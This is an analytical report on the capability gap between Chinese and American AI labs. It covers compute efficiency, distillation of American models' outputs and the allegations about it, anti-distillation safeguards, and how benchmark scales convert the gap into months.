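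Post-training makes better use of compute by letting a lab improve a model without paying for another pre-training run. Most of the work is inference, which suits Huawei's chips. But it still takes a lot of computing power. In 2025 DeepSeek blamed the growing gap between open and closed models partly on how little compute open-model developers could put into post-training.

Several sources have told Interconnects that American data companies are selling training tasks to Chinese labs, possibly including many of the same tasks that American labs use, though the size of this trade is uncertain.

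### Is efficiency a Chinese advantage?

Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group says Chinese labs found forms of attention that need less compute because they were short of it, and that American labs can be "token hogs" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

It is true that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published most of the recent advances described above. But many of the underlying ideas came from elsewhere:

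| Method | Earlier work | Use by American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google researchers, from 2017 | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4, Nvidia's Nemotron |
| 8-bit training | IBM researchers, by 2019 | Likely; Nvidia builds its chips for it |
| Sparse attention | OpenAI researchers, 2019, in a simpler form | Not disclosed for the best models |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta researchers, 2024 | Not disclosed for the best models |
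| Muon | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Not disclosed for the best models |
| Compressed keys and values | DeepSeek, 2024 | Not disclosed for the best models |

The last column is mostly empty because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say very little about how their best models work. They don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation a token takes. These labs probably use the published methods, especially since they spend billions of dollars a year on inference. They may also have better methods that they keep secret, so comparing Chinese and American labs' publications mainly shows which labs publish more.

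Prices don't settle the question either. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures businesses' use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But that is what customers pay, which includes any profit the seller makes. A company with a popular model can charge far more than its computing costs, while one with many close rivals can't.

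Ideally, we would compare the training compute of two equally capable models released at the same time. The closest pair we have is V3 and GPT-4o. V3 needed much less compute, but it also benefited from seven more months of progress in everyone's methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss took even less chip time than V3, but it was a smaller and later model.

Interconnects says Z.ai is likely "far more compute efficient" than OpenAI and Anthropic. That could be right, given what Z.ai achieves with its budget, but Interconnects offers no measurement. It also says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals, and the flagship GLM models can't process images. A lab that targets fewer skills can need less compute even if it doesn't use compute more efficiently.

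The best direct evidence we have concerns the number of tokens a model uses to answer a question, and it points the other way. DeepSeek measured this in late 2025 for V3.2 and for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that it allowed to reason at greater length:

| Average tokens per question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 23,000 |
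| Codeforces (programming) | 29,000 | 22,000 | 42,000 | 77,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 16,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed) | 15,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 35,000 |

If we add up the average token counts for all eight tests DeepSeek ran, V3.2 used 14% more tokens than GPT-5 and 36% more than Gemini. Speciale needed more than twice as many tokens as Gemini to match its scores. Moonshot's model at the time, Kimi K2 Thinking, used 86% more than Gemini on the seven tests it took. DeepSeek acknowledged the problem and noted that V3.2 often checked its work repeatedly for no reason.

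A model that uses 36% more tokens than another has to use at least 26% less computation per token to match the other's total. V3.2 may well have done so, but we can't tell without knowing how much computation Gemini needs. These figures are also a year old, and newer models may compare differently.

Chinese labs are very good at saving compute, and since 2024 they have led the published work on reducing the compute needed to handle long texts. But there is no good evidence that they need much less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to reach the same capability at the same time.

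### How long an efficiency advantage can last

Other developers copy published designs quickly. A South Korean model from August 2026, described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), has the same number of layers, width, and arrangement of 256 experts with eight in use as DeepSeek-V3. Its developers halved the number of attention heads to 64, a change they took from Moonshot's work on Kimi K2. DeepSeek's sparse attention first appeared in September 2025. By June 2026, Meituan had a modified version running in LongCat, and *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists it among the components of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

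An American lab could do the same, perhaps sooner. DeepSeek converted an existing model to sparse attention with less than a trillion tokens of extra training, so a lab wouldn't have to wait for its next big pre-training run. DeepSeek has also released some of its code for Nvidia chips, including the program that overlaps communication with computation in V4.

Some of these methods are less useful to a lab with better hardware. DeepSeek wrote software to scale 8-bit numbers in small groups because the H800 couldn't do this by itself, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can. A lab whose chips have faster connections also spends less time waiting for data, so it gains less from hiding that wait.

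Post-training should be harder to copy, because a lab can publish how it creates its tasks without releasing the tasks. But American labs have plenty of their own tasks and more compute to train on them.

In the earlier example of the invented companies Big and Small, Small's methods were twice as efficient as Big's. If Big adopted them, its effective compute would rise from about twice Small's to about four times Small's. Its lead would then grow from eight months to nearly 16, assuming the leader's effective compute still triples every year.

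To prevent that, Small has to keep finding new methods as fast as Big can copy the old ones. DeepSeek has moved quickly so far. It previewed V4-Pro in April 2026, and by September the base model of V4.1-Flash performed about as well in the company's own tests. By the usual formula, V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, less than half of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the new design.

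## How much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' models

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own methods explain part of how Chinese labs keep up with less computing power. Chinese labs can also learn from American labs, and so benefit from chips that American companies paid for. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers, use that model to grade its own model's answers, buy the same training tasks as the leader, or watch what the leader releases and try the ideas that evidently work.

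Of these four practices, only training on a model's answers and using a model as a judge count as distillation, which American labs forbid when the aim is to build a competing model. Buying tasks and watching rivals are ordinary business. People arguing about "copying" often group all four together, although the practices save different amounts of money.

### Why following is cheaper

A lab needs worked solutions to teach a model to solve physics problems. American labs pay experts, hired through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to write them. A follower can get them from the leader's model instead. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says the American AI company Zyphra also prefers models to people for this work because models are vastly cheaper and nearly as good.

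Training one model on another's outputs can take little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that much text would cost $40,000.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so the accusations against Chinese labs are about training on the text that the models produce. The most valuable text is the model's step-by-step reasoning, because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. American labs usually hide this reasoning.

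A strong model can also judge another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A short program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether a research plan is any good. Using an existing model as the judge saves a lab from training its own or paying people to mark the attempts. But a large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, according to Lambert and Brand in *Open models recap*. Suppose each attempt is 50,000 tokens long and the judge costs $10 per million tokens. Marking 30 million attempts would then cost $15 million, almost a third of our estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training. A lab could afford that if the judge made a big difference, but the best models are also slow, and the lab's chips might sit idle waiting for marks.

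Training tasks are cheaper for a follower because a data company that has designed a task for one lab can sell it again at little extra cost. Florian Brand, who tracks open models, suggests that Chinese labs may get a discount by buying later. The market seems to be new. When he and Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, visited Chinese labs in April 2026, researchers there described using surprisingly little outside data, though Brand isn't sure they told the two everything. By July, Brand and Lambert were hearing about new Chinese data companies and about labs that wanted to buy from them. American labs can't stop this trade by protecting their models, since the tasks come from data companies.

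Followers also gain a lot from knowing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because labs put more effort into something once another lab has shown it is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program within seven months, knowing little more than the broad outline of the design. The team's program scored 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and took about half as much computation to train.

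Reasoning models spread the same way. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and several other labs had their own versions within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth as much computation as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that his company's costs were low partly because it was catching up instead of advancing the frontier.

Still, a lab can't learn how to build a model just by seeing a finished one. MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research computing for experiments, which they could have skipped if the leaders' releases had contained everything they needed to know.

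### What American labs and agencies allege

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had been banning accounts it suspected of distillation. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

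Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave numbers for three Chinese labs. In June the company wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The last column below uses Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

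| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June 2026) | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

Anthropic says it used internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations to identify the labs in the February report. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to the new model within 24 hours.

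Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, but the details are specific, and the MiniMax episode is hard to explain as ordinary use. The evidence shows that the labs collected a lot of data, but not how much the data improved their models.

The US government has made broader claims. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since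 at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show that the companies need it. A lab may use distillation heavily because it is cheap, even if it could manage without it.

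The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 oddly includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after both. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but then training on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help explain the versions that alarmed investors in January 2025.

The agencies also say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). We estimated that K3's pre-training alone would take about 51 days on the 20,000 chips Moonshot reportedly leases. Fable's outputs could therefore have shaped only the last stages of training, and Lambert thinks they probably had no effect on K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Moonshot may still have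 collected plenty of Fable data for its next model.

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov reports. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied similar claims, saying Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation in Anthropic's letter, according to The Standard (2026).

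American companies do this too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026).

### How much distillation adds

The ideal experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with American data and once without. Brand doubts that anyone will publish this result for a leading Chinese model, because the lab would have to reveal how it got the data.

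Epoch AI has made the best attempt at an estimate. It looked at what happened when DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs:

| Model | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen with 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen with 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Judged by MATH alone, distillation seems to reduce the pre-training compute a lab needs by a factor of a hundred or more. On GPQA the saving is only several-fold, and the smallest model does badly. An estimate based on one narrow test therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

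There is little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation but also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

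Even a threefold saving in compute from distillation would be worth 12 months if the leader's effective compute triples every year, and nearly six months if it grows tenfold a year. The whole Chinese lag is four to nine months on the estimates we started with, so without distillation it might be twice as long.

Lambert thinks the effect is much smaller. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot took 150–400 billion tokens of data. Olmo 3, which he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. He accepts that the data could have meaningfully improved the two labs' post-training, but he doesn't think it was crucial.

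His main argument rests on the order in which a lab trains a model. Worked examples from a stronger model help most at the start of post-training, when they show the model being trained roughly how to tackle a task. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they don't show what this model gets wrong. The lab still has to pay for the chips that generate its own model's attempts, which account for most of the computing cost. It also needs hard tasks, reliable ways to check the answers, and software that can run everything at scale. Collecting another model's answers provides none of these, though a strong model can help write the tasks. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's improvement entirely to reinforcement learning.

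DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that a model could learn to reason without any worked examples. Beren points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a plain pre-trained model using only reinforcement learning. That version worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

The best model may not be the best teacher. Lambert says that the leading open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and that many researchers have tried and failed to improve on it using newer teachers such as GLM-5.2. He isn't sure he could make an Olmo model smarter even with access to Claude's full reasoning.

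Lambert also dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude as negligible, perhaps too quickly. By his own assumption, they contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, compared with the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. But they included fewer than a fifth as many examples, and some only asked Claude to grade answers. Claude probably contributed little to DeepSeek's models, though this conclusion doesn't account for whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

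I find another of the podcast's arguments more persuasive.

Anyone can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 and train on its outputs, including its reasoning. Lambert and Brand point out that if outputs were enough to catch up with Moonshot and Z.ai, plenty of labs would have done so by now. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert describes Inkling's scores as decent but not at the frontier.

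That shows only that distillation isn't a sufficient explanation. A Chinese lab could be excellent at reinforcement learning and still have gained a few months from American data. Lambert himself thinks that in a field where American models are well ahead, a lab can gain a few months by using their answers to get started. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is probably too high for the flagship models of 2026, because much of its evidence comes from 2025, when worked examples accounted for more of a model's ability.

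scaling01 found that the scores of leading Chinese labs had risen faster than those of American labs since about August to October 2025. This might reflect more distillation, but it might equally reflect the ease of following, a focus on popular benchmarks or luck.

### What the new defences may reveal

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The company had restricted access to Claude's hidden reasoning, trained software to recognise attempts to extract it and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests set off the safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

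Anthropic also gave up revenue from trillions of paid tokens, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The four campaigns in the table above total roughly 0.5 to 1.1 trillion tokens, so either distillation was more common than in those figures or Anthropic also turned away a lot of other traffic.

OpenAI strengthened its defences in November. In its own tests, simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time, according to its *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

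If distillation cuts compute needs threefold, losing it should eventually add six to 12 months to the gap. If Lambert is right, the gap should barely change, except in fields that are new to Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

It will take a while to find out. Chinese labs still have the data they collected before October, and they can learn from one another's open models. The defences mainly protect hidden reasoning, so a customer can still save Claude's ordinary answers. KultureGeek notes that even if extraction falls at Anthropic, the distillers may have moved to another provider. If the gap stays the same, the reason could be that distillation didn't matter much or that it continued.

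A wider gap would be just as hard to interpret, because the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips only five weeks after Anthropic announced its safeguards. Both measures should hurt independent labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai the most, so knowing which companies fall behind won't do much to separate the two effects. Knowing the fields in which they fall behind may help more. A shortage of chips should slow progress generally and delay releases, while the loss of American data should matter most in fields where American models have a big lead, such as research-level physics, which the CritPt benchmark tests.

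### Paying for a rival's progress

Anthropic told the senators that distillation turns "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors, but that figure is too high if it refers to what Chinese labs gain. Most hyperscaler spending goes on equipment that serves customers or does work unrelated to frontier models, and Chinese labs can't copy data centres through distillation. Followers benefit most from the labs' spending on research, and Anthropic's research computing cost about $4.1 billion in 2025.

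Some of the followers' computing also runs on American chips. Lambert describes distillation as a way for labs that have money but can't buy enough chips to get more computing power. When a Chinese lab pays for a billion tokens from Claude, it is in effect renting the chips that produce them. The estimate that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents doesn't include this computing power.

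Anthropic argues that people who ignore distillation will wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed. Anthropic supports the controls, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the logic is sound. A small gap doesn't show that chips are unimportant if the follower is learning partly from models trained on the leader's chips. Distillation also means that an American lab can't expect its lead to grow in proportion to its research budget, because some of what it discovers will make its rivals' next models cheaper.

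Distillation helps a follower only with things the leader's model can already do. In our earlier example, Big's lab had 7.5 units of effective compute and Small's had 3.6. If distillation made Small's compute go three times as far, Small would have the equivalent of 10.8 units and should be ahead. But Small would still have only 3.6 units for developing abilities that Big's model lacks, because there would be no answers to copy.

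Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood a new model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader can also keep its best models private.

A model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes surpass it. Lambert believes that Anthropic trained one of its mid-sized Claude Sonnet models partly on outputs from the larger Opus, and for a time Sonnet was better. But Anthropic had also improved its training in other ways. A Chinese lab could likewise use outputs from American models to get close to the frontier with less computing power and save its scarce chips for its own research, but it would need that research to succeed to take the lead.

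## Measuring the gap in months

Measuring the gap in months requires a single scale for comparing models that may have been evaluated on different tests, and a record of when American labs reached each point on that scale.

### One scale from many tests

The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrowed its method from school exams. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an unknown capability, θ, and each task has an unknown difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

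chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. As its capability rises, the chance approaches but never reaches 100%.

Software estimates the capabilities and difficulties by starting with guesses and adjusting them until the predicted chances of each model solving each task fit the actual results as closely as possible. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high capability.

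Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI expresses capability in points, and every additional 200 points triple the odds.

In the evaluation it published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28 points:

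1,260 − 800 = 460 points

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving any given task. (The factor of three is rounded. CAISI's later reports give a factor of ten for 400 points, which would make it 14.) How much that matters in percentage terms depends on how hard the task is:

| V4's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10 points |
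| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The two models' odds of success on a whole benchmark differ by a factor of less than 12.5, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can solve. On PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times V4's.

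A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 32% of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and V4 would have looked better if mathematics had counted twice.

### From points to months

By CAISI's measure, V4 was eight months behind. It scored 800 points, about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before V4.

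Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, rests on the same idea but uses whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks. Each benchmark gets a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's slope measures how sharply its scores rise with capability. As scaling01 explains, a benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating models of similar strength. For a sense of the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

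Models rarely have exactly equal scores, so measuring the gap requires a rule for what counts as a match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That was above GPT-5, which was then 8.4 months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 and was 5.0 months old. So Kimi K2.6 was between 5.0 and 8.4 months behind. If we draw a straight line between the two American models' scores, the frontier passed 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the gap 6.8 months.

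Epoch AI uses a rule that gives the low end of that range. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. By this rule, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4. No Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, by the end of that year. Kimi K2.5 passed it a month later, by about a point.

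Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is for open-weight models, which is nearly the same as an estimate for Chinese models because the best Chinese models in this period were also the best open-weight models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, which covers January to late May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every score. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the redraws.

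This rule is lenient because the less certain the scores are, the easier it is for a follower to count as level. If the open model must score higher outright, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grows from four months to six. The same data give an average difference of 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. One set of scores can therefore give a gap of four, six or more than eight months, depending on how we convert the scores to months.

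### The estimates for 2026

Some of the best-known estimates cover only hacking, or "cyber", skills. One is the gap of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, which many news reports applied to Chinese AI in general. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other test requires a model to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an even weaker Claude model released seven months before it, so the four-to-seven-month range understates DeepSeek's lag.

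AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network test weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

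Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind in October, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap at 2.7%, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Source | Date | Models behind the frontier | Method | Gap |
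|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford | Spring 2026 | Best Chinese model | Arena votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks, some private | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Public and private benchmarks | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
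| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its own cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | 3% |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | ECI for cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index | 47 against 65 points |

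The figure of "up to nine months" in Tom's Hardware is a projection, so it doesn't belong in the table. Tom's Hardware starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then adds the further lag it expects from tighter chip controls and defences against distillation.

### How a model can be 3% and eight months behind

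Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Scores are capped at 100, so they bunch together near the top as models improve. Models with similar scores in that range can still differ greatly in what they can do.

In CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, the model averaged 96.3% on three mathematics tests, and GPT-5.5 averaged 98.3%. On those tests alone, V4 was two percentage points behind. CAISI estimated an eight-month gap by also including harder tests, which the best models had not yet mastered.

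The GLM-5.2 evaluation shows the same thing more starkly. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest American model in that comparison, by 97.8% to 95.0% on one mathematics test, but scored only 42% on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a drop larger than the whole gap Bloomberg Intelligence reported.

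Hard tests soon become easy for new models. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The best score in CAISI's July results was 57%, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. With an American model at the maximum score, Chinese models can only gain ground on that test, even if American models keep improving.

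Percentages are even less useful on scales with no natural zero, such as ECI. Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5 and Claude Fable 5's was 160, so K3 was 2.8% behind in score and four to five months behind in time. On CAISI's scale, V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce that figure to 20% without any change in the models.

Stanford's 2.7% has this problem too, because Arena's ratings are also points on an arbitrary scale. Kimi K3 had a web design rating of 1,679 at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At that level, 2.7% is 45 points. If Arena's points convert to odds as CAISI's do, voters would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. But voters mostly judge things they can check quickly, so this near-even split doesn't show whether one model could finish a day's programming that the other couldn't.

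The tests disagreed most about Kimi K3 itself, within weeks of its release in July 2026:

- It came top of an Arena coding leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, as The Information reported.
- On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.
- On ECI, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.
- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.
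- It never achieved the most serious kind of attack in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Moonshot's choice of benchmarks made K3 look strong. It published results on 35, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 points out that none tested cyber skills and hardly any tested serious mathematics.

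The results are compatible because K3 was excellent at building web pages but well behind at breaking into networks. For a single overall figure, ECI is better than Arena or the Intelligence Index because it covers more fields and adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty.

### The argument over private tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's estimate of the gap was six months longer. Most of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of them, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, use questions that are not public.

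A lab can train its models to do well on a public test, deliberately or not. Interconnects says that many labs buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores affect its share price. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis found it roughly steady.

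CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

An evaluator that fixes its tests in advance can't drop those with unwelcome results, but it can still choose kinds of test on which one side is already known to be weak. A better reason to trust CAISI's overall finding is that Chinese models also do badly on public tests of the same skills. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 41%. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on a mathematics test but scored only 40% on the public hacking benchmark Cybench, against GPT-5's 73.5%. AISI, which answers to a different government and used its own tasks, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of the same Claude model that CAISI did.

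Artificial Analysis has since made its own index harder, with a similar effect. In July, Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, after the company changed several tests and added 657 private business tasks, Fable 5 scored 50 and K3 scored 44, according to a copy of its announcement in The Code. The changes to the tests doubled the gap between the two models. The private tasks may not be the main reason, since some of the other new tests are harder. On one that requires every detail of an answer about long documents to be right, the best model scored only 33% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

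CAISI's tests changed as well. Its May evaluation included abstract reasoning, on which V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The July report lists no abstract reasoning benchmark. Some of the drop in the gap from eight months to six may therefore come from the choice of tests.

### Looking back and looking forward

CAISI found that V4 was eight months behind by matching it with GPT-5, so the result would have been the same whether GPT-5.5 had scored 1,000 or 1,500. Every backward-looking gap has this weakness. If the leader makes a big jump, catching up gets much harder, but the gap in months hardly changes at first.

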